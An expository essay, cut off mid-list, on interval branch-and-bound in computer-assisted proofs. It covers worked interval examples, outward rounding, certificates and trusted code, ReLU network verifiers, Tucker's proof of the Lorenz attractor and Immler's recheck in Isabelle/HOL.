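# Interval branch-and-bound in computer-assisted mathematical proofs, and its lessons for neural network verification

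## Proving an inequality by cutting a box into smaller boxes

Interval branch-and-bound is a method for proving that a function stays below a given value everywhere on a region. A computer cuts the region into boxes and calculates, for each box, an upper bound that holds at every point inside it. If the bound is below the given value, the box is settled. If not, the computer cuts the box in two and calculates a bound for each half. If the process ends, every point of the region lies in a settled box, so the inequality is proved.

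Mathematicians have used the method on problems they could not solve by hand. Tucker (2002), in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, used it to prove the existence of the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic set that simulations of a crude 1963 weather model had long suggested. Thomas Hales, who with Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of equal balls, recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that learning about interval arithmetic in 1993 helped him decide to work on the conjecture full-time. Programs that prove properties of neural networks mostly follow the same scheme. In all these cases, a computer reports that every box is settled, and someone has to decide how much of that report to accept without checking.

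### Bounding a function on a whole box

Testing a function at many points proves nothing about the points in between. *Validated Numerics for Pedestrians* (Tucker, 2005) gives the example of 1 − 2exp(−ρ²(x − 1/2)²), which equals −1 at x = 1/2 for every ρ. When ρ is one million, the function is negative only between about 0.4999992 and 0.5000008, and it is very close to 1 almost everywhere else. A point drawn at random from [−5, 5] has about a one in six million chance of landing where the function is negative. Someone who sampled a hundred thousand points would most likely conclude, wrongly, that the function is positive.

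Interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore developed in the 1960s, deals with all the points at once. It computes with intervals instead of numbers, and the result of each operation contains every value that the exact operation can take:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd
- division multiplies by the interval of reciprocals, and needs a divisor that does not contain 0

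A box is a product of intervals, one for each variable, so it is a segment for one variable and a rectangle for two. To bound a function on a box, we replace each variable in the formula with its interval and each operation with its interval version. Each step gives an interval that contains all the true values, so the final interval contains every value the function takes on the box. Functions such as sine and square root also have interval versions, which are based on where the functions rise and fall.

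The enclosure is always correct but often loose. For x − x on [0, 1], the subtraction rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], although the true answer is 0 everywhere, because the rule treats the two copies of x as independent. This is called the dependency problem. Algebra removes it for x − x, but Solovyev and Hales (2013) point out in *Formal Verification of Nonlinear Inequalities with Taylor Interval Approximations* that x − arctan(x) behaves much the same way near 0 and no such simplification is available.

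Smaller boxes reduce the overestimate. For example, x − x evaluates to [−w, w] on an interval of width w, so halving the interval halves the error. Tucker states the general rule that if every sub-expression of the formula has a bounded rate of change, the overestimate shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the box.

### Why finitely many boxes are enough

Let D be the box on which we want to prove that f stays below c. Suppose a finite list of smaller boxes covers D, and the interval upper bound for f on each of them is below c. Any point x of D lies in at least one of these boxes, and f(x) is at most the upper bound for that box, so f(x) < c. The argument doesn't depend on how the list was found or whether the boxes overlap.

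Such a list exists if f is continuous, stays strictly below c on D, and has interval bounds that tighten as boxes shrink. Solovyev and Hales argue by compactness. Each point of D has a small box around it on which the interval bound is below c, and because D is closed and bounded, finitely many of these boxes cover it.

A continuous function on a closed box has a maximum M, and here M < c. Suppose the interval bound on any smaller box exceeds the function's true maximum there by at most K times the length of that box's longest side. Then the bound is below c on every box whose sides are all shorter than (c − M)/K, which proves the inequality on that box. A search that always halves the longest side eventually makes all remaining boxes that small, so it stops.

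Subdivision can take a long time because the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of variables. Cutting each side of a box into sixteen pieces makes 16 boxes in one variable and nearly 17 million in six, the largest number of variables in any of the Kepler inequalities. In *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) judged that plain interval arithmetic with subdivision would work in theory but need an enormous number of boxes in practice. They used sharper bounds built from derivatives, but kept the same covering argument.

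### A worked example: x(1 − x) is below 0.3

This inequality follows immediately from calculus, since the maximum of x(1 − x) on [0, 1] is 1/4, at x = 1/2. Knowing the maximum makes it easy to see what the interval method is doing.

On a box [a, b] inside [0, 1], the factor x lies in [a, b] and the factor 1 − x lies in [1 − b, 1 − a]. Neither is ever negative, so the upper end of the product is b(1 − a). The search starts with the whole domain and works down. In the left half it goes like this:

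| Box | Upper bound b(1 − a) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 1 | split |
| [0, 1/2] | 1/2 = 0.5 | split |
| [0, 1/4] | 1/4 = 0.25 | leaf |
| [1/4, 1/2] | 3/8 = 0.375 | split |
| [1/4, 3/8] | 9/32 = 0.28125 | leaf |
| [3/8, 1/2] | 5/16 = 0.3125 | split |
| [3/8, 7/16] | 35/128 ≈ 0.2734 | leaf |
| [7/16, 1/2] | 9/32 = 0.28125 | leaf |

The right half is the mirror image of the left, because replacing x with 1 − x leaves the function unchanged. Its leaves, the boxes settled without further splitting, are [1/2, 9/16], [9/16, 5/8], [5/8, 3/4] and [3/4, 1]. The whole search makes seven splits and ends with eight leaves. The split tree is the record of which boxes the search split, and along which variable, down to the leaves.

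The small leaves are clustered near x = 1/2, where the function comes closest to 0.3. Once the search has cut at 1/2, the bound overshoots the true maximum on a box by at most half the box's width, so K is 1/2. The function's maximum is 0.05 below 0.3, so the bound proves the inequality on every box narrower than 0.1. Repeated halving first gives a width below 0.1 at 1/16. An even grid of that width would have needed sixteen boxes.

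Proving a tighter bound takes more splitting. For "below 0.26", the boxes next to 1/2 have to shrink to width 1/64. For the true claim "at most 1/4", the search never stops, because a box of width w that ends at 1/2 has the upper bound 1/4 + w/2, which always exceeds 1/4. Rewriting the function as 1/4 − (x − 1/2)² proves the claim without any splitting. On [0, 1], x − 1/2 lies in [−1/2, 1/2] and its square lies in [0, 1/4], so the function lies in [0, 1/4]. This works because x appears only once in the new formula, so interval arithmetic can't lose the dependency between separate occurrences of x.

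### Rounding

The table uses exact fractions, but computers usually keep a fixed number of digits. Each interval operation then needs outward rounding, also called directed rounding, which rounds the lower end down and the upper end up to numbers the machine can store. The interval gets slightly wider and still contains the exact one.

Ordinary rounding, to the nearest storable number, can produce false theorems. Suppose a machine that keeps three decimals is checking the claim that xy is at most 0.3 for x in [0, 0.520] and y in [0, 0.577]. The claim is false, because the product at the far corner is 0.30004. Rounding to nearest turns this into 0.300, so the machine accepts the claim. Rounding up gives 0.301, so the box fails the test. The search then splits the box, and the piece containing the corner keeps failing.

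So outward rounding never lets the program prove a false inequality, though it can make a true one harder to prove. If the inequality holds by a margin smaller than the rounding error, the program can't reach a result. Solovyev and Hales therefore allow their search to return true, return false, or stop without an answer, either because of numerical instability or because the boxes have become very small without a definite result.

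The eight leaves above still suffice in three-decimal arithmetic. The endpoint 7/16 is 0.4375, which has four decimals, so the leaf [3/8, 7/16] widens to [0.375, 0.438] and its neighbour to [0.437, 0.500]. Their bounds rise to 0.274 and 0.282, still below 0.3. The two boxes now overlap slightly, which is harmless. If the program had rounded the shared endpoint inward for each box, it would have left a gap between 0.437 and 0.438.

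### What a reader has to believe

The result of such a computation depends on three things. First, the theorem that reduces the original problem to inequalities on boxes must be correct. The inequality for x(1 − x) needs no reduction, but the reduction for the Kepler conjecture fills a book, and correct computation can't make up for a mistake in it. Second, the bound on each box must be valid, so the program has to evaluate the right formula with correct interval operations and round outward every time. Third, the boxes must cover the domain.

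The covering claim is easy to overlook. If [7/16, 1/2] is removed from the list of leaves, the seven remaining bounds are all still correct, but the proof no longer covers the points just below x = 1/2, where the function is largest.

Search programs tend to be long and full of tricks for speed, so their results are hard to take on faith. A search program can therefore output a certificate, which is data that a separate program, the checker, uses to recheck the result without repeating the search. The checker then accepts or rejects the certificate.

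*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the idea with the problem of colouring each point of a graph red or green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. If such a colouring exists, the colouring itself is the certificate. If none exists, a closed loop with an odd number of lines certifies this, because colours cannot alternate around it. A user who has such a loop does not need to know the harder fact that every uncolourable graph contains one. Similarly, someone checking a finished list of boxes does not need the compactness argument, which matters to whoever writes the search and wants it to stop.

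For interval branch-and-bound the natural certificate is the split tree. Write S for "split at the midpoint" and L for "leaf", and list the left half of each box before the right. The entire certificate for x(1 − x) is then

SSLSLSLLSSSLLLL

With several variables, each S would also have to specify which variable to halve. The checker takes the starting box [0, 1] from the statement of the theorem, halves a box wherever it reads S, and evaluates b(1 − a) wherever it reads L. Because the string contains no boxes and the two halves of a box always make up the whole box, no box can be left out. Solovyev and Hales designed their certificates for the Kepler inequalities in a similar way. Their search returns a tree, which determines the sub-boxes once the starting box is given. By a trivial theorem, if f < 0 on both halves of a box, then f < 0 on the whole box.

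The checker still does about half as much arithmetic as the search. A tree with m leaves has m − 1 splits, so the search evaluates 2m − 1 boxes (15 here) and the checker evaluates only the m leaves (8 here). The difference is larger only if the search also does work to choose where to split. The main benefit is that the reader has to trust a much shorter program.

The trusted code base is all the software and hardware whose correctness the result depends on and which nothing else checks. With a certificate, it no longer includes the search program, but it still includes the checker. The checker in turn needs a compiler, an operating system and a processor, and McConnell and colleagues note that a strict verification of any program would have to extend to all of them. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they write of the checker, in *A Framework for the Verification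 of Certifying Computations*, that "it is all the user has to trust". For interval proofs, the trusted code base also includes the routines that do the outward rounding.

Checking the proof inside a proof assistant, a program that accepts a theorem only if it follows by fixed logical rules, further shortens the part of the list that concerns mathematics. HOL Light, which Hales and colleagues used for most of their work, has ten rules of inference and three axioms, all in a kernel of a few hundred lines that every theorem must pass through. A bug in the surrounding code, such as the routine that multiplies two intervals, can stop a proof from going through, but it cannot produce a false theorem unless the kernel is also faulty. People still have to read the final statement and its definitions to confirm that the proved theorem is the one they intended.

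### The same search on a neural network

A ReLU network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, layer by layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, with fixed weights, and adds a constant. It then applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. The resulting function is continuous and consists of linear pieces.

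A network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output satisfies a condition for every input in a given region. Typically, the region is the box of all images that differ from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and the condition is that the correct label keeps the highest score. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, stress that the verifier must prove that no counterexample exists, and that failing to find one is not enough. They also show how to add the condition to the network as extra layers, so that the verifier has to prove that a single output is positive on the whole region. This is the same kind of problem as bounding x(1 − x), with the inequality reversed.

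Most modern neural network verifiers use branch-and-bound, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026). One of them, α,β-CROWN, won this year's international competition for such tools, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Under the competition's rules, a tool that answers "violated" must supply an input that breaks the condition, and the organisers run the network on that input. A tool that answers "holds" doesn't have to supply comparable evidence, and its answer stands unless a rival tool produces a valid counterexample.

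Verifiers differ in what they split, and a toy network from Bunel and colleagues is small enough to show the difference by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each in [−2, 2], and two neurons, a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂). The output is y = −a − b, and the claim is that y > −5. Interval arithmetic on the whole square puts a and b each in [0, 4], which gives only y ≥ −8. This bound is loose because interval arithmetic bounds a and b separately, even though they can never both be positive, since x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ are negatives of each other.

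Input bisection splits the input box, here by halving both sides of the square to give four smaller squares. When both inputs lie in [0, 2], a is at most 4 and b is 0. When x₁ lies in [0, 2] and x₂ in [−2, 0], each neuron is at most 2. The other two squares are symmetric to these, so y ≥ −4 on all four. The proof has three splits and four leaves.

Activation splitting instead splits on whether the input of a ReLU is positive or negative. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then a = x₁ + x₂ and b = 0, so y = −(x₁ + x₂) ≥ −4. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then a = 0 and b = −(x₁ + x₂), which gives the same bound, so one split is enough. But the two pieces are triangles, and interval arithmetic on the original square would still give b the range [0, 4] in both, so the verifier has to use the inequality that defines each piece. Each leaf is therefore a system of linear inequalities, and the verifier settles it by showing that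 the system has no solution with y ≤ −5.

Input bisection works with any activation function, but *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that it does not scale to inputs with many dimensions. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and halving the range of each one once makes 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Activation splitting does not depend on the number of inputs in this way, and it always ends, because a network is linear once every ReLU has a fixed sign. N ReLUs still allow up to 2^N combinations of signs, as *Learning to Split* (2025) points out, so the method is practical only when most branches are settled long before every sign is fixed. Bunel and colleagues found input bisection highly effective on small problems with few inputs. It fell short on larger image networks, so they developed a new rule for choosing which ReLU to split.

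## Tucker's proof that the Lorenz attractor exists

Tucker had to bound a function that, unlike x(1 − x), has no formula to evaluate on each box. Finding its value at a single point requires following a solution of a differential equation until it returns to a given plane. Interval arithmetic still works for this, but the program has to move each box along the solutions, and much of Tucker's algorithm is devoted to keeping the boxes small as they move.

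### The equations and Smale's question

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations as a crude model of the atmosphere:

- x₁′ = −σx₁ + σx₂
- x₂′ = ρx₁ − x₂ − x₁x₃
- x₃′ = −βx₃ + x₁x₂

The prime stands for the rate of change over time, so the equations give a velocity at every point of three-dimensional space. The classical constants are σ = 10, β = 8/3 and ρ = 28. With these values, the flow shrinks every volume by a factor of almost a million per unit of time. In simulations, almost all trajectories settle onto a set of zero volume, where they circle one of two fixed points for a while, then the other, in no regular pattern. Trajectories that start close together soon separate.

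For decades nobody could prove any of this for the equations themselves. John Guckenheimer and Robert Williams built a geometric model, an artificial flow that has the desired properties by definition. Mathematicians came to understand the model well, but they didn't know whether Lorenz's equations behave like it. A few computer-assisted proofs in the 1990s established that the real equations have chaotic trajectories, but only in sets so thin that a randomly chosen starting point would miss them. In problem 14 of his 1998 list of problems for the next century, Stephen Smale asked whether Lorenz's equations have the dynamics of the geometric model.

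Tucker answered yes. His theorem states that for the classical constants the Lorenz equations have a robust strange attractor, and that the flow has a unique SRB measure, which is spread over the whole attractor. These terms have precise meanings:

- An attractor is a set that draws in every trajectory starting near it, and that contains a trajectory passing arbitrarily close to each of its points.
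- It is strange if almost any two trajectories that it draws in are at some time at least a fixed distance apart, however close together they started.
- It is robust if it survives small changes in the coefficients.
- An SRB measure (after Sinai, Ruelle and Bowen) is a probability distribution that gives long-run averages. For almost every starting point near the attractor, the average of a quantity over time equals its average under this distribution.

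### From a flow to a map of the plane

Tucker first changes coordinates, mixing x₁ and x₂ and leaving x₃ unchanged. All coordinates from here on are the new ones. Near the origin, the velocity is roughly (11.8x₁, −22.8x₂, −2.67x₃), so trajectories move away from the origin along the x₁ axis and toward it along the x₂ and x₃ axes.

He then looks only at the plane x₃ = 27, which contains the two fixed points that the trajectories circle. The return map R sends each point of this plane to the point where its trajectory next comes down through the plane. This reduces a continuous motion in three dimensions to the repeated application of a two-dimensional map. R is undefined on an almost straight line, Γ, whose points flow into the origin and never return. Points just to the left and just to the right of Γ leave the area around the origin in opposite directions, so R jumps there.

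The computer has to establish three facts about R:

1. **A trapping region.** There is a region N of the plane such that R sends every point of N, except those on Γ, back into N.
2. **A field of cones.** Each point of N has a cone, meaning a range of directions at least 5° wide. The derivative of R describes what R does to very short arrows, and it carries every arrow in the cone at x to an arrow in the cone at R(x).
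3. **Expansion.** Arrows in the cones eventually grow. After n returns their length is at least Cλⁿ times what it was, for some constants C > 0 and λ > 1.

The first fact shows that something attracts trajectories, but this could be a single stable periodic orbit, as Tucker (2013) points out in the lecture slides *The Lorenz attractor exists*. The other two facts rule this out, because nearby points that differ in a cone direction move apart. If the expansion is strong enough, it also provides the trajectory that comes close to every point of the attractor.

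The slides describe the three facts as "open conditions" and "perfect for interval methods". A condition is open if it still holds after any sufficiently small change. If the true image of N lies inside N with room to spare, a slightly oversized enclosure of the image also lies inside N. The search could not prove that x(1 − x) is at most 1/4 because that claim leaves no such room. Openness also makes the result robust without extra work, since slightly different coefficients satisfy the same strict inequalities.

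### Following a rectangle from plane to plane

Euler's method is the simplest way to follow a differential equation on a computer. It treats the velocity at the current point as constant for a short time and moves the point accordingly. This introduces an error, because the velocity changes along the way. Tucker accounts for this error by first finding a larger box that no trajectory from the starting set can leave during the step. He then uses interval arithmetic to compute the range of velocities in that box, and moves the starting set by the whole range.

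A one-dimensional example shows how this works and what goes wrong. Take x′ = −x, start anywhere in [1, 1.2], and run for a time of 0.1. As the larger box, try [0.8, 1.2]. Velocities there lie in [−1.2, −0.8], so within the step a trajectory falls by at most 0.12 and stays in the box. At the end it lies in

[1, 1.2] + 0.1 × [−1.2, −0.8] = [0.88, 1.12].

The enclosure is correct because it contains the true set of end points, which is about [0.905, 1.086]. But the enclosure has grown from width 0.2 to 0.24, while the true set has shrunk to about 0.18. More precise arithmetic doesn't help, because adding two intervals adds their widths. Boxes never get narrower with this method, so it can't prove that an attractor draws in nearby trajectories.

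We can fix this by following the two ends separately. A trajectory starting at 1 stays in [0.88, 1] and finishes in [0.9, 0.912]. One starting at 1.2 stays in [1.05, 1.2] and finishes in [1.08, 1.095]. Trajectories can't overtake each other on a line, so all those that start between these two also finish between them, in [0.9, 1.095]. The box has shrunk from width 0.2 to 0.195.

Tucker does the same with the corners of a rectangle. The outermost points of a rectangle's image usually come from its corners, and the program checks this at every step using certain partial derivatives. Where one of these derivatives might be zero, the program follows a whole edge instead of a corner, which gives a somewhat looser bound.

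Each step carries a rectangle from one plane to a parallel plane a short distance away, rather than advancing it for a fixed time. The program chooses planes perpendicular to the largest component of the velocity. It widens the rectangle a little, extends it towards the next plane to form a box, and computes the earliest time at which a trajectory could touch a side wall. If a trajectory might touch a side wall before reaching the next plane, the program moves that plane closer. It then bounds the crossing time and computes a rectangle containing the points where the trajectories land. When another component of the velocity becomes the largest, the program switches to planes perpendicular to that component. At each step, it also encloses the derivatives of the flow, which determine how the cone turns and how much the arrows in it grow.

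### Splitting whatever gets too wide

Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes lose accuracy when the flow rotates the sets they enclose. Suppose a flow rotates a square by 45° at each step. The smallest upright square that contains the rotated one is √2 times as wide. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the computed one is sixteen times as wide. In the Lorenz flow, this wrapping effect causes strong stretching in one direction to widen the computed set in every other direction, including those in which the true set is contracting.

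Tucker's Algorithm 2 limits the damage by never letting a rectangle get wider than a preset value, max_size. The program keeps a stack of rectangles and repeats the following until the stack is empty:

1. Take a rectangle from the stack.
2. If it is wider than max_size in some direction, bisect it in every such direction and put the pieces back on the stack.
3. Otherwise, if it has returned to the plane x₃ = 27, move it to the output list.
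4. Otherwise, carry it one step further and put the result back on the stack.

A small rectangle picks up only a small error from each turn. Contraction also becomes visible indirectly. The flow pulls each piece towards the attractor, so pieces that start side by side return on top of one another, and their union can be a thin strip even if no single piece becomes thin.

In the x(1 − x) example, a failed bound triggered each split. Tucker's program has no bound to test while it follows a rectangle along the flow. It splits only when the rectangle's image becomes too wide, and it cuts the image itself rather than the starting rectangle. The pieces are therefore most numerous where the flow stretches most, rather than where an inequality is tightest.

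The difference affects how much work a checker could skip. A checker for x(1 − x) needs only the leaves of the search tree, but the position of a returning rectangle depends on every step and split before it, so rechecking it by the same method would mean repeating them all.

### Growing the region from one rectangle

The program builds the trapping region N because nobody knew it in advance. Tucker divides the plane into a grid of squares with side 1/128 and stores each square as three whole numbers. He starts with a single square near the point (4.90, 2.84) and gives it a cone of directions between 0° and 10°.

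The program flows this square around until it returns as a list of overlapping rectangles that together cover the square's true image. It adds every grid square that meets one of these rectangles to N, then flows the new squares in the same way. Once it has flowed every square in N without finding a new one to add, R sends N into N, and the first fact holds.

The program builds the cones as it builds the region. Each new square gets the cone of the rectangle that landed on it. If a later rectangle lands on the same square with directions outside that cone, the program widens the cone and flows the square again, because the earlier result covered only the narrower cone. To limit repetitions, it makes each new cone 1.5 times as wide as necessary and at least 5° wide. The second fact holds once no cone needs further widening.

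The process stopped at 7,260 squares, which form one of the two branches of N. The equations stay the same if x₁ and x₂ both change sign, so changing both signs for these squares gives the other branch without further computation. The 14,520 squares have a total area of about 0.9, in a 12-by-12 part of the plane.

No theorem had guaranteed that the process would stop. With a coarser grid or looser enclosures, the region might have kept spreading. Tucker says the novelty of his method is that he constructs an algorithm whose successful execution is the proof.

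Once the run has finished, the order in which the squares joined N no longer matters. Another program could take the final squares and cones, flow each square once, and check that the image lands inside N with its directions inside the cones. It wouldn't have to enlarge N or the cones, or repeat squares whose cones had changed. In this respect the final list is like a certificate, although checking it still takes a rigorous solver for differential equations.

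### Why the computation stops near the origin

Trajectories that start on Γ never return, and those that start close to it can take arbitrarily long to do so. If the flow near the origin were exactly linear, a trajectory entering a cube of half-width r through its top would take about log(r/|x₁|)/11.8 to leave through a side, which grows without limit as x₁ approaches 0. So no finite number of Euler steps can follow every point of a rectangle that lies across Γ until it returns.

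Tucker therefore puts a cube around the origin, with each coordinate between −0.1 and 0.1. When a rectangle lands entirely on the top of the cube, the program stops stepping and uses a formula for where the trajectories come out. For a linear flow the formula is simple. A trajectory that enters at (x₁, x₂, r) leaves at

(±r, x₂(|x₁|/r)^1.93, r(|x₁|/r)^0.225),

where the exponents are ratios of the three rates 11.8, 22.8 and 2.67.

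The Lorenz equations are not linear, because they contain products of variables. A normal form is what such equations become after a change of coordinates that removes unwanted terms. Call the three rates λ₁ ≈ 11.8, λ₂ ≈ −22.8 and λ₃ ≈ −2.67. To remove the term with powers n₁, n₂ and n₃ of the three variables from the i-th equation, one has to divide by

n₁λ₁ + n₂λ₂ + n₃λ₃ − λᵢ.

Removing every nonlinear term would make the flow exactly linear, but it requires dividing by numbers, some of which are arbitrarily close to zero. For a dense set of coefficients, some of these divisors equal zero. A proof that had to avoid those coefficients could not show that the attractor is robust.

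So Tucker removes only the terms with n₁ < 10 or n₂ + n₃ < 10, because their divisors stay away from zero. Each remaining term contains at least the tenth power of x₁ and at least ten factors from the other two variables, so it is tiny inside the cube. The true flow there differs from a linear one by errors on the scale of 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the program can use the linear formula.

The program must still account for the change of coordinates, which moves points in the cube by up to 0.005. It enlarges each rectangle by that amount in every direction on entry, and by 0.00557281 when it converts back on leaving. It also widens the cones both times. The proof still works with these adjustments because the cones are very narrow when they reach the cube and the expansion near the origin is enormous. If a rectangle lies across the surface that flows into the origin, the program cuts it along that surface,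 and the two parts leave the cube on opposite sides.

This part of the proof is mostly pencil and paper, but it also relies on two programs. The first, smalldiv.cc, computed 19,386 divisors to show that none of them is zero. The smallest was about 0.0112. The second, coeff.cc, computed the first 186,576 coefficients of the coordinate change, which Tucker needed to start an induction proving that the infinite series converges. Both programs use interval arithmetic with outward rounding. Tucker then typed the conclusions of the whole analysis into the main program as constants, so a reader has to check both the estimates and the typing.

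### How much expansion is enough

Tucker was surprised to find that the Lorenz equations have regions of N where R shrinks all arrows, whereas the geometric model assumes that R stretches arrows in the cones by more than √2 everywhere. At the right end of the upper branch, the computed factor falls to 0.6804, though a sharper computation could bring it close to 1. At the left end it falls to 0.1186, and this shrinkage is real, because the attractor there runs almost parallel to the direction in which R contracts.

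A trajectory reaches the strongly contracting ends only after passing close to the origin, where the stretching has no upper limit. By then it has expanded enough to outweigh the later contraction. Tucker therefore multiplies the expansion factors along whole segments of a trajectory instead of requiring expansion at every return.

The total has to exceed 2 because of the jump at Γ. Repeated returns stretch a short segment in a cone direction, but the map cuts the segment in two whenever it lies across Γ. The longer part is at least half of the segment, so if it more than doubles before the next cut, it becomes longer than the segment it came from. This repeats until one piece reaches across a whole section of the attractor, and its images then cover everything. If the growth factor between cuts were less than 2, the map could cut the segment into ever shorter pieces.

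To prove the growth, Tucker picks a set F that contains the part of Γ inside N. On the upper branch, F consists of the squares with x₁ between −1/2 and 2. The program expansion.cc starts from the squares that trajectories enter on leaving F. It follows every square the trajectories could visit next, multiplying by the smallest possible growth factor each time, until all the trajectories are back in F. The program would signal an error if the product on return were 2 or less, and it finished without signaling one.

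| Quantity | Computed value | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth by the time a trajectory that left F returns to it | at least 2.7914 | more than 2 |
| Growth per return for trajectories that stay in F | at least 1.7526 | more than √2 ≈ 1.414 |
| Growth in any single return from F | at least 1.06792 | more than 1 |
| Consecutive returns of R outside F | at most 30 | any finite number |

These margins are comfortable. The check uses only the stored squares and factors, and it took a couple of minutes on what Tucker calls a very slow computer.

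Tucker also derives an average growth rate from these numbers. Growth by a factor of 2.79 in at most 31 returns means an average factor of at least 1.033 per return. The printed formula gives 1.033 as a bound on the logarithm of the growth, which should be about 0.033. The theorem does not depend on this value, but a program would have caught the error, which even a careful reader can miss.

### What had to run correctly

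The main program, RODES (Rigorous ODE Solver), takes its interval arithmetic from PROFIL/BIAS, a C++ library written by Olaf Knüppel. Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, counts 3,800 lines in RODES and 8,852 in the library, so about 70 per cent of the code on which the bounds depend is not Tucker's own.

With outward rounding, Tucker doesn't have to work out how rounding errors build up over many steps, because each interval already contains them. This holds only if every relevant operation goes through the library. One ordinary multiplication in the wrong place could make a bound too tight without any visible sign.

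The run took about 100 hours on 20 Sun workstations, ranging from the Sparc LX to the Ultra 1. Tucker reports similar results from other runs on fewer, faster machines. Because every run used the same program, the similar results are some evidence against a fault in one particular computer, but not against a mistake in the program.

The machines exchanged data through a shared text file, with every number written to 17 digits. Tucker says that such numbers convert exactly under the IEEE standard for computer arithmetic. This is nearly right. A number x in the usual double format is recovered exactly if the program prints the 17-digit decimal nearest to x and reads it back as the nearest double. Doubles have 53 binary digits, so x is at least 2⁻⁵³x, or about 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶x, away from its neighbours. Decimals with 17 significant digits are at most 10⁻¹⁶x apart, so the printing error is less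 than half the distance to the next double. With 16 digits, some numbers would not be recovered.

But the argument relies on rounding to nearest in both printing and reading, and an interval program often has the processor set to round up or down. Take the double closest to one tenth, which is about 0.10000000000000000555. Rounded to nearest, it prints as 0.10000000000000001 and reads back correctly. If both conversions round down, it prints as 0.10000000000000000 and reads back as the next lower double, about 0.09999999999999999167. This is harmless at the lower end of an interval, but at the upper end it removes numbers that outward rounding was supposed to keep. Whether this could have happened depends on the rounding mode during printing and reading and on how the system's conversion routines respond to it, neither of which Tucker's paper discusses.

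The practical risk looks very small. The corners of the grid squares are multiples of 1/256, with at most eight decimals, so no rounding mode changes them. An error in the last digit can't reduce 2.7914 to 2. The weakest point is the cones, because the paper doesn't give the margin by which each cone contains the directions that land in it. A containment that held only in the last digit could be false. Such a narrow margin is very unlikely because the program widens its cones generously, but 17 digits alone don't rule it out.

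### What Tucker published, and the bugs

Tucker put the programs on his website, together with a file called ResultFile that holds the outcome of the run he used for the proof, so readers can inspect the outcome directly. He acknowledges there that a program as large as RODES is hard to verify, and offers a much smaller program, validate.cc, as a sanity check.

This program places many points in every rectangle and follows each one to its return using a standard Runge–Kutta method, which is more accurate than Euler's method. It also computes the derivatives of the return map. The user can then compare the landing points and the directions and growth of the arrows with the output of RODES. The program uses no intervals or outward rounding, and Tucker doesn't claim that it proves anything.

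The Runge–Kutta check can expose large mistakes. If RODES had a wrong sign in an equation, or lost some of the pieces after a split, points would probably land where RODES had no rectangle. If all the points land inside rectangles, RODES could still be wrong between the points, or wrong by less than the Runge–Kutta error. The two programs integrate differently, so they are unlikely to share a mistake in the Euler step. But the same person wrote both, so one misunderstanding could affect both.

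Immler writes that Tucker found and fixed bugs in his programs, citing Tucker's web page about his thesis and an article that Marcelo Viana published in 2000. Immler doesn't say what the bugs were or which numbers they changed, and Tucker's 2002 paper doesn't list them. The date of Viana's article suggests that Tucker knew of at least some before he submitted the final version of the paper in June 2001. The kind of bug matters a good deal, because one that makes rectangles too wide wastes computing time or keeps the region from closing up, while one that makes them too narrow, or omits a rectangle, can make a region look trapped when it is not, in which case a successful run proves nothing.

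Others have since repeated the computation with their own code. In the 2005 doctoral thesis *A Numerical Study of the Lorenz and Lorenz-Stenflo Systems*, Ekola calculated the same type of data about the return map by combining numerical integration, optimisation and a normal form near the origin. Ekola's calculation protects better against programming mistakes than validate.cc does, because a different person wrote the code. Immler cites Tucker's bugs as a reason to go further. He rechecked the numerical part with a solver that he had proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, but he assumed the normal form.

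## Rechecking the Lorenz computation in Isabelle/HOL

Tucker's ResultFile lists squares, cones and growth factors, which amount to claims about the return map R that a program can test separately. Immler tested them with a new solver for differential equations, which he had proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. If a bug in RODES had put a false claim into the file, the new solver would have failed to confirm it, so this part of the proof no longer depends on trusting RODES.

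A second solver adds little assurance if it may be faulty too. In his doctoral thesis, *A Verified ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (2018), Immler notes that Mahboubi and colleagues had found bugs in supposedly rigorous solvers, and that Bünger had found a flaw in the mathematics behind an optimisation that one such solver uses. Immler's correctness theorem rules out both kinds of mistake in his own solver. It states that if the solver returns a result for a starting set, that result contains, for every starting point, the return point and the derivative of R at that starting point. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the solver will return a result.

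### From 7,260 squares to 400 entries

Immler counts 7,258 lines in ResultFile, and Tucker counts 7,260 squares in one branch of N. Neither explains the difference, but it can't cause a false claim to pass the check, because the check would fail if a trajectory landed on a missing square.

Immler merged lines into entries that cover larger rectangles, which left 400 entries, or one for about every 18 squares. He also loosened some of the numbers slightly, because his solver's bounds differ a little from Tucker's. He was free to do this, since the proof works with any trapping region that has suitable cones and enough expansion. Each entry contains:

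- a rectangle in the plane x₃ = 27
- the range of rectangles in which its trajectories land when they return
- two angles that bound its cone
- a lower bound on how much R stretches arrows that start in the rectangle and lie in its cone
- a similar bound for arrows that arrive in the rectangle, which Tucker's proof needs for technical reasons
- a yes-or-no value that tells the solver whether to expect trajectories in the cube around the origin

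The rectangles are stored as whole numbers. If an entry's left and right numbers are both g, the rectangle runs from (g − 1)/256 to (g + 1)/256, so it is as wide as one of Tucker's squares.

### Checking one entry

The program check-line-c1 tests a single entry in six steps:

1. It takes the entry's rectangle as the starting set.
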